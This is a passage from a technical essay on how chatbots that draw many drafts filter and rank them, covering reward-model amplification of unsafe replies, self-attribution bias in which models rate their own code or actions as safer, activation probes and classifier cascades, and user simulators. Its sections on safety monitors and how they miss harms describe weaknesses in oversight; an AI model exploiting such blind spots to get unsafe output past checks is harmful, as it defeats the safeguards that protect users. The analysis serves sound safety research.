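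The test with real language models used the same 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, removed drafts with a predicted safety below 0.95, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the rest. Another classifier served as a proxy for the true safety standard. As $N$ rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different ranker, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

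Both runs used the same drafts and the same filter decisions, so the difference came from the rankers. At $N = 256$, 1.6% of selections were unsafe with either ranker because no safe draft had passed the filter. Another 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork were unsafe because an unsafe draft outranked a safe one.

The rise with Beaver is evidence of amplification, but it is much smaller than the simulation's jump to near certainty. All the requests were harmful, so the rates in ordinary chat would be far lower. The safety labels also came from a classifier, which makes mistakes. Developers of a chatbot that draws 16 drafts should probably test the filter and the ranker together.

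### If one model filters and ranks

This experiment used separate models to write, filter and rank replies. The theorem applies to any scorer, including a model that judges its own replies, but sharing weights could make the problem better or worse.

Suppose a model wrongly treats a combination of two medicines as harmless. Because of this one error, it may draft confident advice to take both, predict that the advice is safe, and rate it highly for being specific and useful. A separate ranker might have the right information and mark the advice down. In the notation above, a shared mistake gives $B$ a heavier upper tail, because the unsafe drafts that pass the filter are the ones the ranker is least likely to penalise.

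Sharing weights could help with harms that the model partly detects. A borderline draft might barely pass the filter with a predicted safety of 0.82, but the information that lowered its safety score could also lower its quality rating. The model would then probably select fewer borderline drafts and more drafts whose harm it misses altogether. This effect depends on what the quality ratings measure as well as on the shared weights. LaMDA's quality ratings didn't cover harm, so a harmful reply could score well on all of them.

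Unlike the scores in the simulation, LaMDA's scores had a ceiling of 5. A ceiling makes the system less likely to pick an unsafe draft, but only to the extent that good safe drafts reach it. Suppose 1% of the drafts that pass the filter are unsafe, and 40% of these get the top score, compared with 20% of the safe ones. With many drafts and ties broken at random, the system picks an unsafe draft about 2% of the time, which is double the unsafe share of passing drafts but far from certainty.

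### Limiting the ranker's influence

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose is constrained pessimistic sampling. Instead of always showing the top draft, the system picks at random from the drafts that passed, giving better scores a higher but limited chance. If $m$ drafts passed and $r_i$ is the score of draft $i$, limited to a fixed range, the chance of showing it is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{m}\max\left(0,\frac{r_i-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

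The system chooses $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ controls how cautious the selection is. For four drafts with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, $\beta = 1$ gives selection probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With $\beta = 10$, they are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%, which is close to ignoring the ranker.

If the allowed scores span a range $R$, no draft can be more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random. The simulation used $R = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, so the limit was a factor of five. Since 2.5% of the drafts that passed the filter were unsafe, the system could show an unsafe draft at most 12.5% of the time, however many drafts it drew. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. At $\beta = 0.02$, where the method is close to always picking the top draft, the rate reached 15% with 8,192 drafts.

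This limits amplification but doesn't reduce contamination, because the method can't identify which drafts the filter accepted by mistake. It also weakens the ranker's influence whether the ranker is good or bad. With Skywork and 256 drafts, the method showed unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-scoring draft. When the ranker is right, the method deliberately shows some users a worse reply than the best one available.

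### Judging safety in the same conversation

LaMDA's filter needs the least computation because the model rates its reply right after writing it and reuses computation it has already done. However, the reply's position in the prompt can affect the rating. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The model rated the action either in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from the user, or in a follow-up to the model's own earlier turn.

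Models tended to rate their own actions as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In the code test, they rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% in a follow-up, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another setting, the change of format made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, so the cause seems to be the layout of the conversation.

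This bias is a bigger problem for filtering than for ranking. A uniform rise in safety scores leaves a ranking unchanged, but it lets more unsafe candidates clear a fixed threshold. In the code test, ratings also rose more for broken patches than for working ones. The bias was often much weaker for text from other models, so a developer who sets the threshold using another model's replies may not notice it.

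Khullar and colleagues recommend having the model judge replies in a new conversation, but then it can't reuse the computation from generating them. They tested prompted models, whereas LaMDA was trained on human safety labels. That training may have reduced its bias toward its own replies, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Reading the model's activations

A filter can also use the activations of the model that wrote the replies, without asking that model for a verdict. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, and a probe is a small classifier that can be trained to predict from them whether a reply is harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives a reason to prefer probes to prompted questions. In its tests, a safety model's stated verdicts failed to separate some unsafe uses of software tools from safe ones, but a probe on the same model's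 activations could distinguish them.

Probes add almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The separate classifiers in the 2025 version of Anthropic's system increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

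Accuracy varies a lot between tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the last layer of one small Llama model had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. F1 accounts for both missed harms and false alarms. In *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), Jiao, Liu and colleagues combined information from many layers and beat leading open safety classifiers while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. Cunningham and colleagues also got their best results by using every layer.

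Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short messages and tested them on attack requests in very long prompts. A simple probe missed 99% of these requests, while their selected design missed 3%. Long conversations could cause similar failures in a chatbot's filter, although the study covered only users' messages. On the weighted error measure, the selected probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of messages to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

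### Do shared weights mean shared blind spots?

A filter built on the activations of the model that writes the replies will probably miss whatever that model misinterprets. Cunningham and colleagues have the most relevant data, though they studied a different kind of overlap. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe nearly matched the larger classifier at catching harmful replies, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

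The two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the larger classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. So a probe and a separate classifier can correct some of each other's mistakes. But the study didn't measure whether the probe fails on the same topics as the model that writes the replies, which is the main concern when a model judges its own replies. The separate classifiers weren't very independent either, since Anthropic built all of them from its own models and trained them on similar data.

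Anthropic then compared four complete systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, with a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, with a separate classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

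The saving is large, though part of it came from newer models and better engineering. The safety gain from adding the probe is much less certain, because the last row is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 queries and the row above it on five in 569,000. Refusals also rose slightly. The improvement from the first row to the second suggests that a filter should read the reply together with the user's message, since a reply can look harmless on its own.

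A generate-and-rank system can rank its $N$ drafts first, then have a separate classifier check them from the top down until one passes. This selects the same draft as filtering everything before ranking. If the classifier rejects one draft in ten, independently of rank, the system needs about 1.1 checks per turn instead of 16 when $N = 16$. A probe or the model's own rating could still screen the whole batch with little compute, leaving the separate classifier to check the draft that the user is about to see.

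## Simulating the listener to score a reply

When a chatbot rates its own drafts for safety or quality, it is predicting how people would react to them. Agüera y Arcas therefore describes LaMDA's judging step as an imaginary audience. In his account, the user sees the winning reply from "twenty or so" two-turn inner dialogues, in which the model proposes a reply and then responds to it as a critic.

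Agüera y Arcas compares this critic to how the writer George Saunders edits fiction. In Longreads' *How a Story Becomes a Hopeful Thing* (2017), Saunders describes reading his draft as a first-time reader might, while watching the needle of an imaginary meter in his forehead that runs from positive to negative. In *A Swim in a Pond in the Rain* (2021), which Agüera y Arcas quotes, Saunders states the assumption behind this method, that "our reader reads pretty much the way we do". He admits this is a weird assumption but points out that people in a cinema sometimes all gasp at once.

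The comparison with Saunders fits LaMDA only loosely. LaMDA's critic rates replies without writing down a reader's thoughts. It learned those ratings from crowd workers, so using it means assuming that the user reads like most of the raters. Saunders's assumption that the reader reads like the writer applies better to a model prompted to judge its own drafts without such labels. Saunders also rewrites a passage when his reaction to it turns negative, whereas LaMDA's judging step could only choose another draft.

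The essay also has a small sourcing problem. Agüera y Arcas is right that LaMDA's filter uses the same model that writes the replies, but he quotes a description of the filter from the Meena paper, in which Adiwardana and colleagues don't say this about their own filter.

### Whose reaction is the model predicting?

A simulated audience can be the average rater, a described persona or the particular user in the conversation. Suppose again that a user complains about a neighbour's barking dog, and one candidate reply suggests asking the neighbour to bring the dog in at night.

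The model can simulate the average rater by predicting whether most raters would approve of a reply, as LaMDA does. Raters would probably approve of sensible advice, but the prediction reflects the user's circumstances only if the raters took them into account.

To simulate a persona, the system describes a reader in the prompt and asks the model to react as that person. For example, a tenant who is afraid of a neighbour might reject advice that another tenant would accept. The reaction depends on the description, and somebody (or the model) has to decide which people to describe.

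To simulate the user, the model writes the user's likely next message, such as "I've already asked them twice." This prediction can draw on the whole conversation, but it may also include an invented fact that the user never mentioned. The system then has to turn the predicted message into a score, for example by checking whether the user sounds satisfied.

### The Rational Speech Act model

Cognitive scientists had a mathematical model of speakers who imagine their listeners well before LaMDA. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed what became the Rational Speech Act model. It starts with a literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and considers every state of the world $s$ in which it's true:

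$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,T(u,s)$$

$P(s)$ is how likely the listener thought $s$ was beforehand, and $T(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 otherwise. The speaker then chooses an utterance by predicting what this listener would conclude:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying it, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the speaker favours the best option. Finally, a more sophisticated listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

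$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to point out the blue circle and can say only one word. A literal listener has a 50% chance of picking the right object after hearing "blue" and a 100% chance after hearing "circle". With equal costs and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker therefore says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third.

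Suppose the sophisticated listener hears "blue". A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time and "square" the other half, while one who meant the circle would say "blue" a third of the time. The listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60%, although "blue" is equally true of both objects.

This speaker is almost a generate-and-rank system. The candidates are words, and a simulated listener scores each one by its chance of being understood, minus a penalty. At $\alpha = 4$, the speaker picks "circle" 94% of the time, and as $\alpha$ rises further, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring word.

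The model predicts people's behaviour well in games of this kind. Frank and Goodman had 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use and 263 bet on which object a speaker meant. The average bets had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the model's predictions. For listeners, the correlation was still 0.87 after leaving out the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. (The listener predictions also used another group's bets on which objects stood out, so the formula didn't do all the work.)

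A conversation is much harder to model than three coloured shapes because nobody can list everything a reply might mean. The basic score also measures only whether the listener understands the message, so a cruel but clear reply can score well. Scontras and colleagues describe later versions in which the speaker has other aims too, such as politeness.

### A listener that guesses the chatbot's persona

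*Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) applied the model to chatbots that play a character. The chatbot is supposed to stay consistent with a few sentences that describe the character, such as "I am a blonde girl with short hair".

The first test measured how well three chatbots could rank replies for consistency. Each of 542 conversations came with 31 possible replies, 10 of which contradicted the character. When the chatbots ranked the replies by probability, they put a contradictory one first in 42% to 47% of conversations, compared with 32% for choosing at random. In one example, a chatbot playing a blonde girl gave "brown" a probability of about 6% in a contradictory reply, but gave "blonde" only 0.2% in the real reply.

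The remedy is an imaginary listener who tries to guess which character is speaking. The system runs the same chatbot with its own character and with two distractors, which are characters from other conversations. It then compares the probabilities of each possible next token. Leaving out the conversation and the earlier tokens, the formulas are

$$L(i \mid u_t) \propto S_0(u_t \mid i)^{\beta}\,p_t(i)$$

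$$S_1(u_t \mid i) \propto L(i \mid u_t)^{\alpha}\,S_0(u_t \mid i)$$

where $S_0(u_t \mid i)$ is the ordinary chatbot's probability for token $u_t$ when it plays character $i$, and $p_t(i)$ is the listener's belief before that token. The exponents $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set how much the listener learns from one token and how much the listener's guess affects the writing.

Suppose the reply so far is "My hair is". Playing the blonde girl, the chatbot gives "brown" a probability of 5% and "blonde" 2%. Playing either distractor, it gives "brown" 5% and "blonde" 0.5%. If the listener starts out considering all three characters equally likely, "brown" leaves the probability of the blonde girl at 33%, while "blonde" raises it to 67%. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, "brown" scores $0.33^2 \times 5\% = 0.56\%$ and "blonde" scores $0.67^2 \times 2\% = 0.89\%$, so "blonde" now ranks first.

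This is self-judging in the strict sense, because the listener consists entirely of the chatbot's own probabilities. The only new training was for a small network that picks useful distractors. The table shows how often a contradictory reply came first, and includes a separate classifier that other researchers had trained on labelled contradictions:

| Chatbot | Probability alone | With imaginary listener | With separate classifier | With both |
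|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 24.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The imaginary listener roughly halved the contradictions, a large reduction for a method that needs no labeled contradictions. But the classifier did far better, and adding the listener to the classifier clearly helped only one of the chatbots. When people rated 250 of TransferTransfo's replies for consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, the listener raised the average from 0.53 to 0.61. The replies were about as engaging as before.

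The imaginary listener scores a reply only by how well it identifies the character, which can make the reply worse in other ways. In one conversation, the user mentions being a recovering alcoholic, and the chatbot with the listener answers that it works in a company and is a workaholic. That fits the character, who has had the same job for 15 years, but it's an insensitive reply. With $\alpha$ set too high, the replies stop making sense. For a character who likes cats and building houses, the chatbot produced "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets".

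### Simulating a described audience

Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, used personas to choose among complete messages. Their method, Explore-Generate-Simulate, helps a person decide what to say in a difficult situation. In one scenario, a teenager's date tries on a jacket that he thinks looks bad and asks for his opinion. GPT-4 carries out every step:

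1. Explore: it writes three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one. For the jacket, the unorthodox advice is to compliment the joy it brings her.
2. Generate: it writes three messages for each single piece of advice and each pair. Four pieces make 10 combinations, so there are 30 candidates.
3. Simulate: it lists the audiences that matter, describes each one's point of view and gives each a weight. It then plays each audience and says which of two candidates would work better.

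For each comparison, a candidate gets 1 point if the audience prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the audience prefers the other. Its total is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c}\sum_a w_a\,\text{compare}_a(c,c')$$

where $w_a$ is the weight of audience $a$. The candidate with the highest total wins.

Suppose an airline has three drafts of a statement about a crash. Draft A apologises, B reassures investors and C says very little. The victims' families, with a weight of 0.7, prefer A to both others and are indifferent between B and C. Investors, with a weight of 0.3, prefer B to both others and are indifferent between A and C. A scores 1.55, B 0.95 and C 0.50. If the families' weight were below 0.5, B would win, so the choice depends heavily on weights that the model made up.

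To test the method, 652 people in the UK rated the messages for eight scenarios from 0 to 10, where 5 meant that the message would neither help nor hurt the sender's goal. Each message got 20 ratings. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs in which the simulated audiences preferred the message that people rated higher, so guessing would score 50%:

| Scenario | Agreement | Direct GPT-4 reply | Average candidate | Selected candidate |
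|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing secrets | 78% | 3.67 | 5.36 | 5.55 |
| Product launch | 67% | 5.73 | 6.03 | 7.05 |
| Marriage argument | 65% | 6.78 | 6.18 | 7.80 |
| Barista | 64% | 5.58 | 4.08 | 5.40 |
| Plane crash | 63% | 6.83 | 6.03 | 7.95 |
| Bargaining | 53% | 4.68 | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| White lie on a date | 43% | 6.12 | 6.75 | 6.70 |
| Dating profile | 41% | 5.42 | 5.41 | 5.05 |

Agreement was fairly good in five scenarios, where the selected message also scored higher than the average candidate. In the other three, the selected message scored slightly lower than average. GPT-4 did worse than guessing on both dating scenarios. In the bargaining scenario, it favored messages that offered to promote an artisan's work on social media in return for a discount, but people rated those messages lower than the rest.

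Liu and colleagues' method scored lower than a direct GPT-4 reply in two scenarios, the barista and the dating profile, although they write that it won in every scenario. Their overall average also counts bargaining twice, the second time without the unpopular advice, which they removed after comparing GPT-4's preferences with people's. Counting each scenario once gives averages of 5.60 for direct replies, 5.72 for all candidates and 6.42 for selected ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from selection, and the advice raised the average candidate's score only slightly. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning but no simulated audience averaged 5.88.

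This result is encouraging for simulated audiences, but the gain of 0.70 points comes from only eight selected messages. The raters were also imagining themselves in the situation, for example as the girl in the jacket. High agreement therefore shows only that GPT-4 and people imagine similar reactions, and doesn't establish that either can predict how a real date would feel.

The method also needs a lot of computation. For each audience, GPT-4 judged all 435 pairs of the thirty candidates three times, making 1,305 comparisons.

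### Looking several turns ahead

A reply can get a good immediate reaction and still make the rest of the conversation go badly. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, scored messages by simulating what would happen afterwards. In one of their scenarios, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

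The model writes two guesses about the mental states involved, such as that a friend is cold and uncomfortable, and two possible messages for each guess. The system simulates up to four more turns of conversation for each of the four candidates. Another model then scores from 0 to 10 how well each side achieved its goal. The system keeps candidates with an average score of at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9. Hwang and colleagues used this selection to collect training examples, so the finished model doesn't have to simulate future turns during a conversation.

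On a benchmark of 450 role-played conversations, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average goal score from 6.11 to 7.48 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.26 to 7.67. Prompting the untrained models to describe mental states before each message raised their scores to 6.67 and 7.30. But trained models played both sides in the main test, which probably made agreement easier. When a smaller trained model was paired with each of four untrained partners on harder scenarios, it achieved its own goal less well than the prompted version did with two of them.

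### Predicting the user's next message

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how the user will answer a draft before the user sees it. They use the prediction to revise the draft, not to rank several candidates.

On each turn, the model can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. If it writes a draft, it also writes the reply it expects from the user. Fixed rules then label this predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. Question marks and words such as "wrong" and "still" count as dissatisfaction. If the label is unsatisfied, the model writes a new draft with the old draft and the predicted reply in its context. After at most three revisions, the user sees the latest draft. In one example, the model predicted a complaint about a weak section on Ultron and rewrote the text before showing it.

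The method never compares the drafts, so if a revision makes the text worse, the user still gets it. A generate-and-rank system could instead predict the user's reply to each of $N$ independent drafts and show the draft whose predicted reply expresses the most satisfaction. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the larger Qwen3-32B played the user in training and testing. After each training conversation, the simulated user also replied to the drafts that the assistant had discarded. If $\tilde u$ is the simulated user's reply to a draft and $n$ is its length in tokens, the prediction loss for that draft is

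$$-\frac{1}{n}\log \pi(\tilde u \mid \text{conversation and drafts so far})$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's probability. Reinforcement learning ran at the same time, with a reward for completing the task and a small penalty for the user's effort, measured by the number and length of messages.

Zeng and colleagues trained versions with and without each part. The scores are the percentage of mathematics problems solved, the percentage of software tests passed and the overlap between the finished document and a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

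| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, simple prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Revision loop, task reward only | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 |
| Revision loop with effort penalty | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Revision loop with prediction training | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| Full method, with both | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

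We can't learn much about prediction from the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, because on coding and writing the model trained that way stopped after its first draft and never used the user's feedback. Among the versions with the revision loop, which are easier to compare, prediction training raised the score on all three tasks, with and without the effort penalty. Most of these six differences are within the margin of error, but it would be a bit surprising for all of them to be positive by chance. With the effort penalty, prediction training also cut the number of replies the user had to write by 8% on coding and 17% on writing.

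Without this training, the model predicted users poorly. Zeng and colleagues scored the word overlap between predicted and actual replies from 0 to 100. For coding, prediction training raised the overlap from 14.0 to 43.8, while reinforcement learning alone left it at 12.8. For mathematics, the overlap reached only 19.7 even with prediction training, probably because it's hard to guess which step of a long solution the user will object to. Prompting a small chat model to predict the user's next message, without training it to do so, will therefore probably give poor predictions.

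The method lets the model ask the user questions, because even a good prediction can't supply facts that only the user knows. The full version almost never asked on mathematics or coding, where the request was nearly complete, but questions made up 33% of its actions on writing. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to encourage more questions, scores fell on all three tasks, by 7 points on mathematics and by 0.3 on writing.

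The experiments included no human users. The assistant learned to predict one simulator and was tested on the same one, so some of its accuracy may come from learning patterns specific to that simulator.

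## How closely simulated audiences match real people

Choosing replies by a simulated reader's reaction works only if real readers would react roughly the same way. Most of the evidence on this comes from user simulators, language models that play the human side of a conversation. Developers mainly use them to test and train chatbots, but ranking drafts by the user's predicted reaction requires the same ability to imitate users.

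### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulators on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the chatbot has to make the right changes in an airline's or a shop's database. The researchers had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, and had 31 models do the same. The chatbot was always GPT-5.2.

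When GPT-4o played a customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. When a conversation went badly, simulators were less likely than people to complain and more likely to politely suggest something else.

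The chatbot succeeded 63.6% of the time with people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a highest rate of 77.8%. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or characters, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models struggled to follow complicated instructions, not because they were more realistic.

The simulators also generally rated the service higher than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the chatbot's human-likeness higher by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality higher by 18%. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

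Telling a simulator about these differences didn't fix them. On 50 of the tasks, a prompt based on the findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. However, the human customers were also paid to play roles, such as a stranded passenger, so they may not have behaved like real customers.

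### What simulators leave out

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) started from real conversations rather than role-play. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which pursued it in new conversations with a chatbot.

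Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave feedback and supplied background. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$, $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

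$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated users' shares of each cluster is zero if the shares are identical and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if no cluster contains both real and simulated users. If half of real users are terse and half are chatty, while a simulator is terse 10% of the time and chatty 90%, the divergence is about 0.10.

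| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, picked at random for each conversation | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Combining two simulators helped only when they behaved differently, and even then the gain was small compared with the remaining gap between simulated and real users. The smaller Llama model was closer to real users than the larger one. UserLM-8b's good result on writing may overstate how closely it matches real users, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

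The absolute Jensen–Shannon divergences deserve some caution. Mehri and colleagues also report two Kullback–Leibler divergences for each simulator, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of their sum. The printed values are about half the sum, perhaps because of how the researchers smoothed the Kullback–Leibler divergences. The order of the simulators is probably more reliable, since it barely changed with different embeddings and clustering methods.

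In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at imitating users who reject a solution or ask for another one. It missed users who write tersely and give orders, and it produced too many greetings, thanks and compliments. As a simulated audience, it may therefore underrepresent people who would be annoyed by a long, friendly reply.

### When the wrong reply wins

Like the judging biases described earlier, these errors change the winner only if they affect some candidates more than others. Suppose the user with the noisy dog next door could get one of two replies. Reply A is long and warm, and explains in detail how to talk to the neighbour. Reply B briefly offers a choice between a note and a call to the council. The ratings, out of 10, are invented:

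| Reader | Share of readers | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 60% | 8 | 6 |
| Impatient | 20% | 3 | 7 |
| Disagrees that talking would help | 20% | 2 | 6 |
| **True average** | | **5.8** | **6.2** |
| Average if every simulated rating is one point too high | | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Average if the simulator makes impatient readers patient | | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Average if the simulator makes readers who disagree react like patient ones | | 7.0 | 6.2 |

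A simulated audience that is uniformly generous still picks B, but one that misjudges either minority or includes only the majority picks A. The wrong reply wins if the simulator overrates it, relative to the better one, by more than the true gap between them, which here is only 0.4 points. Explore-Generate-Simulate can also pick the wrong reply because of its made-up weights.

The average generosity that Zhou and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence about ranking. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is more relevant because it tested whether simulated users respond to a difference between replies. The study used 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator, gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1%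 of each.

A system that used this simulator to avoid annoying people would get the same signal from contradicting them as from agreeing with them. The simulator's responses depended more on the chatbot's accuracy than real users' did. After a challenge, it pushed back 21.1% of the time if the chatbot was right and 48.8% if it was wrong, compared with 19.3% and 23.8% for real users. It sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Overall, the simulator imitates users poorly, though it is arguably a better judge of factual replies.

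Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. It pushed back about twice as often as real users, but much more after challenges (43.4%) than after endorsements (23.6%), so its predictions would be more useful for ranking. Models labeled the conversations for these results, and with one alternative judge, the gap between gpt-6-luna and real users almost disappeared.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied parents with money at stake as they talked to a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent. Some of the parents later paid. A simulator continued their conversations from several points and closely matched the parents who eventually bought. For those who never bought, 13.5% of the simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real ones. For example, the simulated parent asked about the price where a real parent had written "Busy".

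The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest brought the average close to the real one, but only by making the eventual buyers too reluctant, and the simulator still couldn't predict which customers would leave.

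Chen concludes that such simulators respond too favorably to pressure. They do exaggerate the size of the effect, but real and simulated customers give the same ranking of the study's six sales tactics by how often customers then considered buying. The exaggeration would change which tactic ranks first only if something else counted against the pitch, such as the risk of driving the customer away. However, the tactics came up at different points in different conversations, so the study didn't compare them as alternatives for the same turn.

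*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a direct test of order, which ranks chatbots by simulated users' reactions and compares the result with a trusted ranking. The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a τ of 0.56 between a simulated searcher's ranking of ten search systems and one based on human assessors. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

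The agreement in *AutoSim* held where the search systems clearly differed in quality, and it came from the model's ability to judge relevance. The persona added realistic behaviour but wasn't needed for the ranking. Drafts from a single chatbot usually differ much less in quality than separate search systems do, so agreement on the drafts would probably be lower.

### From a state of mind to the next message

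Some methods have the model describe the user's state of mind before predicting a reaction. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested these two steps separately, using real conversations about counselling, emotional support and donating to charity. In the first step, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the best description of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how much they trust the other person. In the second, it sees only a description of the speaker's state of mind and picks which of four continuations fits, so guessing would score 25%.

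GPT-5 scored 93–95% on the first step and 15–17% on the second. Most of the 14 models dropped similarly, to around chance or below. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, which scored 80–87% on the second step. On a sample of 20 of these questions, a professional counsellor got all of them right, while an expert co-author and Gemini 3 Pro each got 80%.

A score far below chance means something drew the models to particular wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations, while the right one apparently came from the real conversation, so the models may have chosen text that was smoother and more like a model's writing. When the researchers used unrelated continuations as the wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 62–95%.

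*DialToM* also makes its test harder than a chatbot's task by hiding the conversation, and scores rose as the researchers restored it. The results are therefore a good reason not to replace the conversation with a summary of the user's feelings, but weaker evidence that models can't predict a user's next message at all.

### Learning from what people did

Training a model on people's behaviour may be an easier way to close the gap between simulated and real audiences than asking it to imagine them. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used experiments in which the news site Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. For each of 2,892 test pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates, a model had to pick the one that got more clicks.

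One of their training methods models the click rate of headline $j$ for article $i$ as

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i+\ell_{ij})}}$$

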